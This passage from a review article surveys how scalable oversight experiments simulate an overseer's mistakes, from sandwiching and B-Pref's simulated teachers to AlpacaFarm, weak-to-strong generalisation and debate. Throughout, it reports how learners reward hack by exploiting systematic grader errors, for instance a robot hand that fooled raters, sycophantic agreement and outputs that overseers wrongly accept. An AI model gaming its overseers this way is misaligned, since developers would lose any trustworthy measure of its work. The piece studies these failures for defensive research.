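# Simulating an Overseer's Errors in Scalable Oversight Experiments

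## Why experiments need an overseer that makes known mistakes

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. It arises because developers train language models partly on human judgement. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. The raters' mistakes therefore become part of the training signal. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision that stays reliable even after models reach broadly human-level performance.

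Raters make mistakes well before that point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists the ordinary reasons: people run out of time or attention, they see only part of what the system did, and some outputs are hard to judge however long one looks. In one example, researchers wanted a robotic hand to grasp an object, but the raters saw only flat renderings of the scene. The system learned to move the hand into the raters' line of sight, which looked the same to them as reaching for the object. In another, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

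In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Much of safety research involves such tasks, for instance deciding what an experiment on current models implies about future ones. They argue that human approval of an answer on these tasks does not indicate that the answer is correct.

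This makes the problem hard to study. Suppose a team devises a new way to supervise a model that drafts legislation, trains the model with it, and finds that the supervisor now approves nine drafts in ten. The drafts may have improved, or the model may have learned to write drafts whose faults the supervisor doesn't notice. The approval rate would be the same in both cases, and if nobody can check the drafts, the team has no other measure to tell them apart. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a study that trains models on a word-guessing game, starts from the premise that direct research on the tasks people care about is infeasible because nobody would know whether the models had achieved the goals.

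### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed practising on tasks that some people can check, while keeping those people out of the training. Researchers pick a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group supervises the model, and the aim is to help them reproduce the judgements of the more capable group. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, with software engineers as the standard, or people who barely know French might supervise a translation model. This kind of experiment is called sandwiching. In the discussion of the proposal, Cotra endorsed a strict version in which no data from the experts may be used in training. A commenter there also suggested an easy way to get non-experts, which is to give people who could do the task too little time or withhold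 some relevant facts from them.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a research design with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they believe it performs reliably, and the experts then assess the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and try again. They hope to find a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because no experts will be available to run the outer loop on the tasks that ultimately matter.

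Their own experiment was deliberately simple and used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice exams, has questions that call for specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words. An educated reader can answer its questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers allowed only five. Five paid participants worked on each task, answering 100 questions alone and a separate 100 in conversation with a 52-billion-parameter chat model. The researchers used answer keys in place of the experts.

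Alone, the participants got 57% of the MMLU questions and 49% of the QuALITY questions right. The model's best results were 66% and 67%. Participants using the model reached 75% and 77%, well below the published estimates for experts of 90% and 93.5%. The researchers excluded one participant per task who had outscored the model unaided (84% and 89%), because sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system would have. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues later reanalysed earlier positive results with simple methods and concluded that those results probably came partly from knowledge that the people had and the models lacked.

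The researchers also needed the answer keys to see that the participants' pooled vote could be overconfident. When its confidence was 99%, the highest level recorded, the vote was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

An answer key lets researchers count a human overseer's errors but not choose them. Some participants in 2022 accepted false claims because the model sounded sure of itself, and the researchers could not turn that tendency off, or double it, to measure its effect on the outcome. People are also slow and expensive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the non-experts with weaker language models and the experts with fixed labels, and ran nine tasks of 128 questions each under many conditions, using about five million model calls. Sandwiching with human non-experts remains in use, and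 *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision, but experimenters who need to vary the errors have to build the overseer.

### What an overseer error is

The learner is the model in training. The overseer is the person, model or program whose judgements train or grade it. A reference overseer is a more reliable judge, available only to the experimenters. For a case x (a question, say) and an output y, write R*(x, y) for the true reward, the score that the output deserves, and Ro(x, y) for the score that the overseer gives. The overseer error is the difference:

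e(x, y) = Ro(x, y) − R*(x, y)

The experimenters know R* and hide it from the learner. Sometimes they compute it directly, and sometimes the reference overseer's score is the best stand-in they have. This assumes that R* exists. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, explicitly assumes that outputs have a quality that one could know in theory, even when nobody can discern it immediately. Experimenters ensure that R* exists through their choice of task. For example, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose programming problems and logic puzzles so that they could check a judge's verdicts against the truth.

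Training raises the average of Ro. Because Ro = R* + e, that average can rise through an increase in either R* or e. A learner that scores well by raising e, without doing the task well, is reward hacking. How vulnerable an overseer is to reward hacking depends on four properties of its errors: how often they occur, their direction, how they vary with the case, and how they vary with what the learner does.

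Rate is how often e differs from zero, and direction is the sign of e. On a pass-or-fail task, a false positive is a bad output that the overseer accepts (e = +1), and a false negative is a good output that it rejects (e = −1). Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm in training, because they teach the learner that flawed work is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. In their experiment, a second model that assessed the first one's answers cut the judge's false positives by 7 to 10 percentage points on three of five pairs of models and barely changed false negatives. A single accuracy figure would not show which kind of error had fallen. The argument that false positives do more harm is weaker when the false negatives all fall on one recognisable kind of good answer, because the learner can then learn to stop giving it.

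That last point depends on where the errors fall. For example, a grader might mark 100 additions, ten of which need a carry, and make ten mistakes, an error rate of 10%. One version of the grader makes its mistakes on ten additions chosen at random on each pass, rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. The other version marks reliably except that it forgets to carry, so it expects 47 + 38 to make 75 and rejects 85. Each version then grades two learners, one that adds correctly and one that drops every carry.

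| Ticks out of 100 | Deserved (R*) | From the random grader, on average | From the grader that forgets to carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner adds correctly | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Learner drops every carry | 90 | 82 | 100 |

Under the random grader, correct addition still pays better, 90 against 82. The errors shrink the reward for being right without reversing it. In general, a grader that flips a share ε of its marks at random gives an average mark of ε + (1 − 2ε)R* per sum, which rises with R* as long as ε is below one half. Under the grader that forgets to carry, the wrong method earns full marks. Only this second pattern can be learned, because a carry is something that a learner can recognise in the sum. It is a systematic error, and the first is a random error. (The random grader has to draw afresh each time. If it always failed the same ten sums, a learner that met them often enough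 could memorise them.)

Marking every answer three times and taking the majority cuts the random grader's error rate from 10% to 2.8%. It doesn't help the other grader, which omits the carry all three times. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, makes the same distinction for human judges. Enough samples will average out noise, but the only way to avoid a systematic error is to ask the judge different questions.

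The example also shows the fourth property. The grader that forgets to carry gives ten marks too few to the learner that adds correctly and ten too many to the one that does not, so its error changes sign with the learner's behaviour. If the learner could also choose which sums to hand in, it could hand in only carrying sums with the carries dropped and still earn full marks. The grader's error rate would then rise from 10% to 100% without any change in the grader. AISI's post describes this danger for debate. Even if a human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the questions that people normally meet, trained debaters may end up sending the judge very different questions, and the judge could be wrong on nearly all of them. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in AI-written research, where training for human approval would concentrate the remaining mistakes among those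 that reviewers are least likely to catch. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor forecast of the rate after it.

Theorists sometimes bound the size of an overseer's errors instead of specifying their pattern. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats each overseer's score as an idealised score plus an error no larger than some σ, and proves that these errors change a penalty computed from the scores by at most twice the sum of the bounds. Such a guarantee holds for every pattern of errors within the bounds, but it is of little use on a pass-or-fail task, where a single mistake is already as large as an error can be.

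### Protocols, and where to put the fault

An oversight protocol is a procedure that uses AI help to support the overseer. Three recur in these experiments:

- In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and the overseer, who may question it, decides whether to accept.
- In critique, a model points out faults in the learner's output before the overseer judges it.
- In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the overseer decides between them.

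*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is the closest to everyday use, where a person usually decides whether to accept one model's answer. Debate is also a proposed training method. In the version that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes, a human's verdict determines the debaters' rewards.

A protocol can help only if it takes over the part of the job where the overseer's errors arise. The word-guessing study illustrates this with the supervisor of draft legislation, who has to read the text, predict its effects, and decide whether those effects serve the stated goals. If an AI assistant took over the reading and predicting, a supervisor who skims would do little damage, but one with a biased view of the goals would do as much as before. The main argument for an overseer that makes known mistakes is that an experimenter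 who doesn't know which faults the overseer has can't tell why a protocol worked, or whether it would work for another overseer.

Experimenters can put the fault in the overseer's judgements or in the learner's aims. Faulty judgements can come from rule-based errors or weak-supervisor errors. Experimenters write rule-based errors into the overseer, for example by using a grading program that does arithmetic without carrying, so they know e exactly. Weak-supervisor errors arise when the overseer is a smaller model or one with less knowledge, information or time. Nobody designs these errors, so experimenters have to measure them against labels or a reference overseer. They often report the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model is closed by a strong model trained by the weak supervisor.

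The remaining approach leaves the overseer as it is and makes the learner adversarial. Experimenters instruct or train the learner to produce bad outputs that the overseer will accept, for example by giving it an adversarial incentive, an extra reward for outputs that the overseer scores higher than the reference overseer does. Kenton and colleagues used a mild form of this in their consultancy experiments, where they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. An adversarial learner tests whether the overseer has weaknesses that such a learner can find, including ones that nobody thought to write in. To test whether a particular weakness spoils training under the ordinary reward alone, experimenters can pair a flawed overseer with an ordinary learner. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* combines the two approaches by writing flaws into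 the overseer and giving the learner extra reward for exploiting them.

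## Errors written into the overseer by rule

An experimenter who writes an overseer's errors by rule knows every one of them and can introduce one kind while keeping everything else the same. A program that follows the rules also gives judgements faster than a person can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used a program instead, allowing up to 20,000 comparisons in a single training run on robot-arm tasks and running each condition ten times. The program answered at once, whereas a person working at the earlier pace would have needed 17 to 28 hours to make 20,000 comparisons.

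### From an assumed error rate to a written one

In the 2017 work, error was an assumption about people. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model, a network that predicts which of two clips a person will choose. In its basic form, the predicted probability of choosing the better clip approaches certainty as the gap in reward between the clips grows. People aren't like that, since someone who means to press the left button will now and then press the right one, however obvious the answer. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. If P is the basic prediction, the adjusted one is:

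P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to a 5% rate of wrong answers on even the easiest comparison. The adjustment also caps the reward model's penalty for failing to predict a single wrong label at −ln 0.05, or about 3. Without it, the penalty would grow without limit as the model became surer of the right answer.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead fits the constant to data, and points out that Christiano and colleagues did not explain why they chose 0.1. They also did not test the constant when they removed other parts of their method one at a time.

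Christiano and colleagues built a synthetic overseer for comparison, but it made no errors and always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the simulated robots, human feedback typically ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, human feedback did about as well or slightly worse for the same number of labels. The researchers suggested that the contractors had made labelling mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at an uneven pace, so that their labels bunched together in a few parts of the game. They did not separate the effects of these possible problems, which would have been very difficult with human raters.

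### B-Pref's simulated teacher

B-Pref turns explanations of this kind into settings of a program. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) call it the first benchmark to evaluate such training consistently without expensive human feedback. Its overseer, which Lee and colleagues call a simulated teacher, has access to the true reward r of every step in a clip. Given clips A and B, it applies four rules in order:

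1. **Skip.** If neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold, the teacher discards the pair, as a person might on seeing nothing worth choosing in either.
2. **Equal.** If the two totals differ by less than a threshold, the teacher marks the clips as equally good.
3. **Preference.** Otherwise it picks A with probability exp(β·S(A)) / [exp(β·S(A)) + exp(β·S(B))], and B the rest of the time.
4. **Mistake.** With probability ε, it reports the opposite of its pick.

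S is a weighted total of the rewards in a clip of H steps, with step t weighted by γ^(H−t). The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the clip with the higher S. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity it always picks the clip with the higher S. The discount γ models short-sightedness. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, and below 1 the early steps count for less, as when a person remembers mainly how the clip ended.

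For example, suppose that clip A shows a robot that walks well and then falls, earning rewards of 8, 2 and 0 over three steps. In clip B the robot gets up and then walks, earning 0, 2 and 7. The totals are 10 and 9, so A deserves to win. A perfect teacher (β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0) picks A every time, while one with β = 1 picks it with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁹), or 73%. Now set γ to 0.9, so that the three steps count for 0.81, 0.9 and 1:

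S(A) = 0.81 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 8.28

S(B) = 0.81 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 8.80

The myopic teacher always picks B when β is infinite, but picks A 37% of the time when β = 1. The effect is stronger in the actual experiments, which used clips of 25 or 50 steps. In a 50-step clip, the first step gets less than 1% of the weight of the last.

Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for Skip and Equal at a tenth of the average reward the learner currently earns over a clip of that length, so the thresholds change as that average changes. If the average were 12, the threshold would be 1.2, and an Equal teacher would label the two clips described above as a tie.

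Each of their test teachers has one fault. Oracle has none, Stoc has β = 1, Mistake has ε = 0.1, Myopic has γ = 0.9, and Skip and Equal each have their own threshold switched on. These faults differ in kind. Mistake makes random errors. Stoc errs mostly on close calls. Myopic makes a systematic error, because it misjudges clips that start well and end badly. Skip and Equal withhold a verdict without ever giving the wrong clip the win. (The 10% in Mistake is also harsher than the 10% of 2017, since every flipped label is wrong, where a random answer is wrong only half the time.)

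Lee and colleagues ran two algorithms against these teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is their version of the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE first explores without any reward, then rescores all of its past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments. Both algorithms did fairly well under Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly under Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, Quadruped, learners did better under Skip and Equal than under the faultless Oracle. One plausible reason is that Oracle has to prefer one clip even when the two are almost identical, which trains the reward model on a difference that barely exists.

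Lee and colleagues also tried a remedy similar to the 2017 assumption. They softened each label, so that the reward model learned to give the reported winner a probability of 95% instead of 100%. This barely helped against the Mistake teacher on the two-legged Walker, so allowing for labeling errors in the reward model's formula was evidently not enough to undo their effect.

### Filtering out the wrong labels

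Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, tried to remove the wrong labels before they did damage. They also ran PEBBLE under most of B-Pref's teachers and raised the Mistake rate as high as 30%, which gives a clearer view of how the faults compare. PEBBLE's average returns on the walking tasks, where higher is better, were:

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 |
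| Equal | 931 | 743 |
| Skip | 904 | 776 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 |
| Mistake, at 30% | 431 | 125 |

Skip and Equal again outperformed Oracle on Quadruped, although returns varied a good deal between runs. The Myopic teacher's short-sightedness did little harm there, probably because a robot that walks steadily looks much the same at the end of a clip as at the start, so the teacher has few chances to err. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels did by far the most damage, even though Cheng and colleagues provided twice as many labels at error rates of 20% and above.

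RIME, their own method, relies on earlier findings that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual mislabelled examples. A label that a partly trained reward model considers very improbable is therefore suspect. For a label that names a winner, the method computes −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to that label. It leaves out labels for which this number exceeds a moving threshold:

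−ln ρ + ρ/2 + an allowance

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels that RIME trusted at the last update. The allowance is large early in training, when the learner keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour and the reward model assigns low probability even to correct labels, and it shrinks later. If −ln p exceeds 3 ln 10, which means the reward model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on the result. Before training the reward model on labels, RIME trains it to imitate the bonus that drives early exploration, because a filter that starts from a random reward model would throw out good labels.

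Averaged over five error rates, RIME scored 838 on Walker and 416 on Quadruped, compared with PEBBLE's 692 and 209. RIME succeeded 86% of the time at pressing a button with a robot arm, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. The two were level on a running robot. Three other algorithms, designed to need fewer labels, mostly did worse than PEBBLE, and one scored only 211 on Walker. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing efficiency had made these methods depend too heavily on label quality.

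The filter has limits. With 500 labels on Walker, RIME's score fell from 909 at a 10% error rate to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of labels at the 30% error rate raised the score to 741.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot, knowing only that it was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels and did far better than PEBBLE. The students probably did not err the way the Mistake teacher does, because 100 labels with a random 40% flipped carry about three bits of information in total, as much as three reliable yes-or-no answers. Their errors probably fell mainly on pairs that were nearly tied, or they had a somewhat different idea of a good backflip from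 the experts.

### Simulated annotators that had to err

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, extended the use of errors written by rule to language models. They wanted a cheap substitute for the crowdworkers who compare a chatbot's answers. They first used a single prompt to ask OpenAI's GPT-4 which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other (66%).

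Training on the single GPT-4 prompt's judgements, however, gave different results from training on people's. With human comparisons, pushing the learner towards higher predicted reward improved its answers up to a point and then made them worse, an effect called over-optimisation. With the GPT-4 prompt, this decline did not occur. A developer who relied on that prompt would have concluded that the learner could train for much longer than it really could. The prompt also rated a simple method, which draws 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, well above reinforcement learning, but human feedback did not support that ranking.

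Dubois and colleagues then made the overseer less consistent in two ways. They replaced the single prompt with a pool of 13 simulated annotators, which ran on three OpenAI models with varied instructions and examples. One was told to prefer long answers, and another to prefer short ones. They also flipped 25% of the labels at random by replacing half of all labels with coin tosses, so they only had to pay for the other half. A thousand comparisons cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers. With this noisy pool, the learner's results rose and then fell, as they had with human feedback.

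The decline came mainly from the random flips. In an appendix, Dubois and colleagues report that the 13 annotators without flips produced no decline, while the single GPT-4 prompt with flips did, so random errors can be enough to cause the effect. It was strongest with both. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation, so the experiment doesn't show that people err at random a quarter of the time. They measured inconsistency as how often one judgement departs from the majority of three others. People scored 0.35, the 13 annotators scored 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with them, and the single GPT-4 prompt scored 0.1.

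The learner cannot predict random errors, but it trains against a reward model that the researchers fitted to only 10,000 pairs, too few for the flipped labels to cancel out everywhere. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse. On that account, random errors in the overseer leave fixed errors in the reward model that the learner can exploit, and it finds more of them as it optimises harder.

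To check the whole simulator, they trained learners by several methods on simulated feedback and on human feedback, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 without existing models, such as GPT-4, that they had not trained themselves. But human raters preferred the learner trained on the noisy pool to an older OpenAI model only 43% of the time, slightly less often than before that training (44%). A learner trained on the consistent GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, and one trained on human feedback 55%. The errors that made the simulator realistic enough for comparing methods also made it a poor overseer for training a model for actual use.

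### Describing the errors to the learner

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, write errors into the overseer and add a label to each training prompt that describes the overseer, including its errors, to the learner. After training, they replace the label with one describing a better overseer than any in training. They hope the learner will have associated its bad habits with the bad overseers and will drop those habits when the label changes.

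One of their two experiments concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A user presents an answer to a one-digit addition, wrong about half of the time, and the learner has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on a suggestibility score s, which sets how much the overseer pays for agreement:

| | Learner says "correct" | Learner says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User's answer is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
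| User's answer is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varies uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. The label is s as a percentage of 1.5, so the learner gets labels from 33% to 100%. In the final test, the label is 0%.

Agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than correcting it when s is above 1, and less when s is below 1. For a learner without labels, only the average of s matters. That average is exactly 1, so calling a wrong answer correct earns as much reward on average as calling it incorrect. If such a learner starts out agreeing with everyone, nothing in the base reward would move it away from doing so.

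Before training, the model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model) wrongly accepted the user's answer in 47.4% of all problems, which was nearly every problem where that answer was wrong. After training, the rate of these false positives was 47.9% without labels and 21.6% with them. Accuracy rose to 73.8% with labels, against 51.5% without. As a control, Harris and colleagues also trained with shuffled labels that had no connection to s, and the false positive rate stayed at 47.6%. Extra text in the prompt therefore made no difference, and the benefit came from the information about the overseer in the labels.

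Harris and colleagues repeated the training with nine random seeds, and the average of 21.6% combines two different outcomes. Six runs learned to follow the label, and the other three kept the model's original sycophancy. The test was also easier than the jump from 33% to 0% suggests. Honesty already earned the highest reward at every label below 67%, so half of the training range rewarded the behaviour that the researchers wanted at 0%, and the learner only had to continue in the same direction. They also chose each run's checkpoint by testing at s = 0.25, inside the range that they had held out of training.

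The flaw in Harris and colleagues' other experiment was political bias. They wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts with opposing political stances and generated responses under four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. By rule, a progressive prompt got a strong response under a progressive profile and a weak one under a conservative profile, and the reverse for conservative prompts. They fine-tuned another small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to imitate these responses, training some copies with the profile's name in the prompt and others without it. In the final test, the profile label described an unbiased evaluator, which did not appear in training.

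The learner trained without labels was even-handed on 49.8% of 1,350 new pairs, and the learner trained with labels on 64.8%. The original model, which never saw the biased data, scored 82.0%. The labels thus reversed a little under half of the drop in even-handedness caused by the biased training. Harris and colleagues reply that the original model isn't relevant to their question, which is whether a learner can recover when the available training data are biased. That is fair, but a developer who had the choice would do better to leave such data out. They also warn that the grader and the generator of the training responses were closely related models from Anthropic, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style.

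### Errors that nobody thought to write

The main objection to this approach is that a rule contains only the errors its author thought of, and several of these experiments support it. The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm favoured whichever answer came first in the prompt, and also favoured answers written by the same model that was judging. These biases came from the underlying models rather than from a written rule, and Dubois and colleagues say there may be others they did not find. Cheng and colleagues list the gap between B-Pref's teachers and real human error as a limitation of their results.

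The objection matters most when a method uses the same rule that the experimenters wrote. RIME filters out labels that don't fit the rest, and random flips tend to produce such labels. If an overseer made the same mistake on every clip of a certain kind, those labels would fit one another, and the filter would be unlikely to catch them. In the sycophancy experiment, the label gave the learner the true value of s. In practice, a developer would have to describe an overseer whose faults are only partly known. Harris and colleagues answer that accurately describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving feedback that accurately reflects what one wants. They may be right, but an experiment can't test this claim if the description is correct by construction.

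Defenders of rule-based errors can reply that these errors are meant to isolate mechanisms, not to resemble people. Lee and colleagues concede that their teachers may not match any real person, and say they changed one thing at a time to see its effect. The word-guessing study described earlier uses the same approach with lazy, negligent and biased overseers. This approach has produced findings that would have been hard to get from human raters, such as that wrong labels do far more harm than missing ones, and that random flips alone can cause over-optimisation. It supports claims about how a given error affects a given training method. It gives much less support to a claim that a method will cope with people, because their errors come mixed together and nobody has a full list of them.

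## Errors borrowed from a weaker supervisor

The best reason to borrow an overseer's errors from a weaker supervisor, such as a small language model, is that the errors come from real limits of ability or information, so nobody has to guess their form. A small model that can't follow long arguments will misjudge them, including ones that no experimenter would have thought to cover with a rule. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) add in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that such errors depend on the individual case, which makes them much harder to correct than labels flipped at random. Like a person supervising a more capable system, the weak supervisor also has biases that nobody knows in advance.

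### A small model teaches a large one

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The largest had taken roughly ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune a large model, the learner, on those labels, mistakes included.
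3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best that the learner could be expected to reach.

The learner usually scores somewhere between its supervisor and the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) says where:

PGR = (learner − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the learner 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half of the gap. A learner that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0. PGR becomes erratic when the supervisor and the ceiling model are close in ability. If the learner gets three more questions in a hundred right, PGR rises by 0.1 when the ceiling is 90%, but by 0.6 when it is 65%.

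The results varied widely by task:

| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks (ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest learners |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size |
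| Reward modelling for ChatGPT (predict which answer people preferred) | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Results were worst on reward modelling, which is the task closest to actual oversight because RLHF trains on a reward model's predictions. In chess, some large models trained on the labels of much weaker supervisors played worse than they did without any fine-tuning. PGR can be positive even when training does this kind of harm, because it measures progress from the supervisor's level rather than from the learner's own starting point.

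Burns and colleagues thought a learner given faulty labels might learn to predict what its supervisor would say, errors included, or might take the labels as a hint about which of its existing abilities to use. They found some of each. Learners agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. In reward modelling, when the learner was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. But larger learners copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

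"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also reduced the learner's copying of supervisor errors by adding a term to the training objective that rewards confidence in the learner's own prediction, even where it contradicts the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest learner, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller learners, though, and none of the methods tested worked in all three settings.

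In these experiments, the weak supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples before the learner's training began. The supervisor never graded the learner's outputs, so the learner couldn't steer towards cases that the supervisor gets wrong. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, and left to future work the question of whether a reward model with a high PGR would withstand a learner that optimises against it. PGR therefore measures how far a learner avoids inheriting the supervisor's errors, but not whether it would exploit them.

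### Weak-to-strong training since 2023

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises earlier theoretical results in which the strong model outperforms its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's errors, and the gain tracks the mismatch between the two models. If that is right, a high PGR depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes as well as on the strong model's ability, and a supervisor whose errors are easy to predict would be a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests.

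*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its statistical framework, training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer, however much data one collects. Burns and colleagues had similarly argued that, with unlimited data, a learner fitted to weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. In one of the 2025 paper's experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models.

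In 2023 experiments, strong models almost always outperformed their weak supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that this often fails when the data change between training and testing, and that the strong model can end up worse than its weak supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, trains the strong model on several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data, and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats the problem as deciding which individual labels to trust, much as RIME did for randomly flipped labels. It warns that weak labels that are both confident and wrong can make learning fail entirely when the data shift. This risk matters for oversight because people want weak supervision for tasks that are,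 by definition, unlike the ones they can check.

AI agents achieved the highest PGR among these studies. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which an open Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised another with 4 billion on a chat dataset. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with access to an evaluation server. The article's full headline adds that the results then "vanished in production".

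One possible explanation is that the agents tuned their method to this dataset and this pair of models. Computing PGR requires true labels, so anyone who uses PGR to improve a method is using information a real overseer would lack. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times, but they set aside their largest model and about half of the language benchmarks to guard against such tuning.

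### Withholding information, time or tools

Experimenters can create a weak overseer by using a small model or by withholding something a capable model needs. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes how studies of debate have weakened the judge. Some hide information from it, typically a text that the debaters can read. Others, including that of Kenton and colleagues, use a smaller model as the judge, or let only the debaters reason in writing before they answer. The paper's own study added a difference in tools, giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge. Experimenters can also limit a human overseer's time, as Bowman and colleagues did in their reading task. The nearest equivalent for a model is probably to prevent it from reasoning in writing before it answers.

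These limits produce different errors, and different kinds of help fix them. A judge that has not seen a story needs someone to quote the right passage, while one that has read it but misunderstood it needs an explanation. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has beaten consultancy in experiments with a hidden passage, but that its advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from debaters supplying evidence rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, likewise doubt that success with artificially limited information will carry over to complex real tasks. However, missing information is sometimes the actual problem, as it was for the raters who saw only flat images of the robotic hand.

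Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also object to the usual way of scoring such experiments, which is to measure how accurate the judge becomes. Imagine a judge that believes whatever the stronger model tells it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of maths questions, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The credulous judge would therefore be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight at all. They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which compares two runs on the same question, one in which the stronger model argues for the true answer and one in which it argues for a false answer:

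ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

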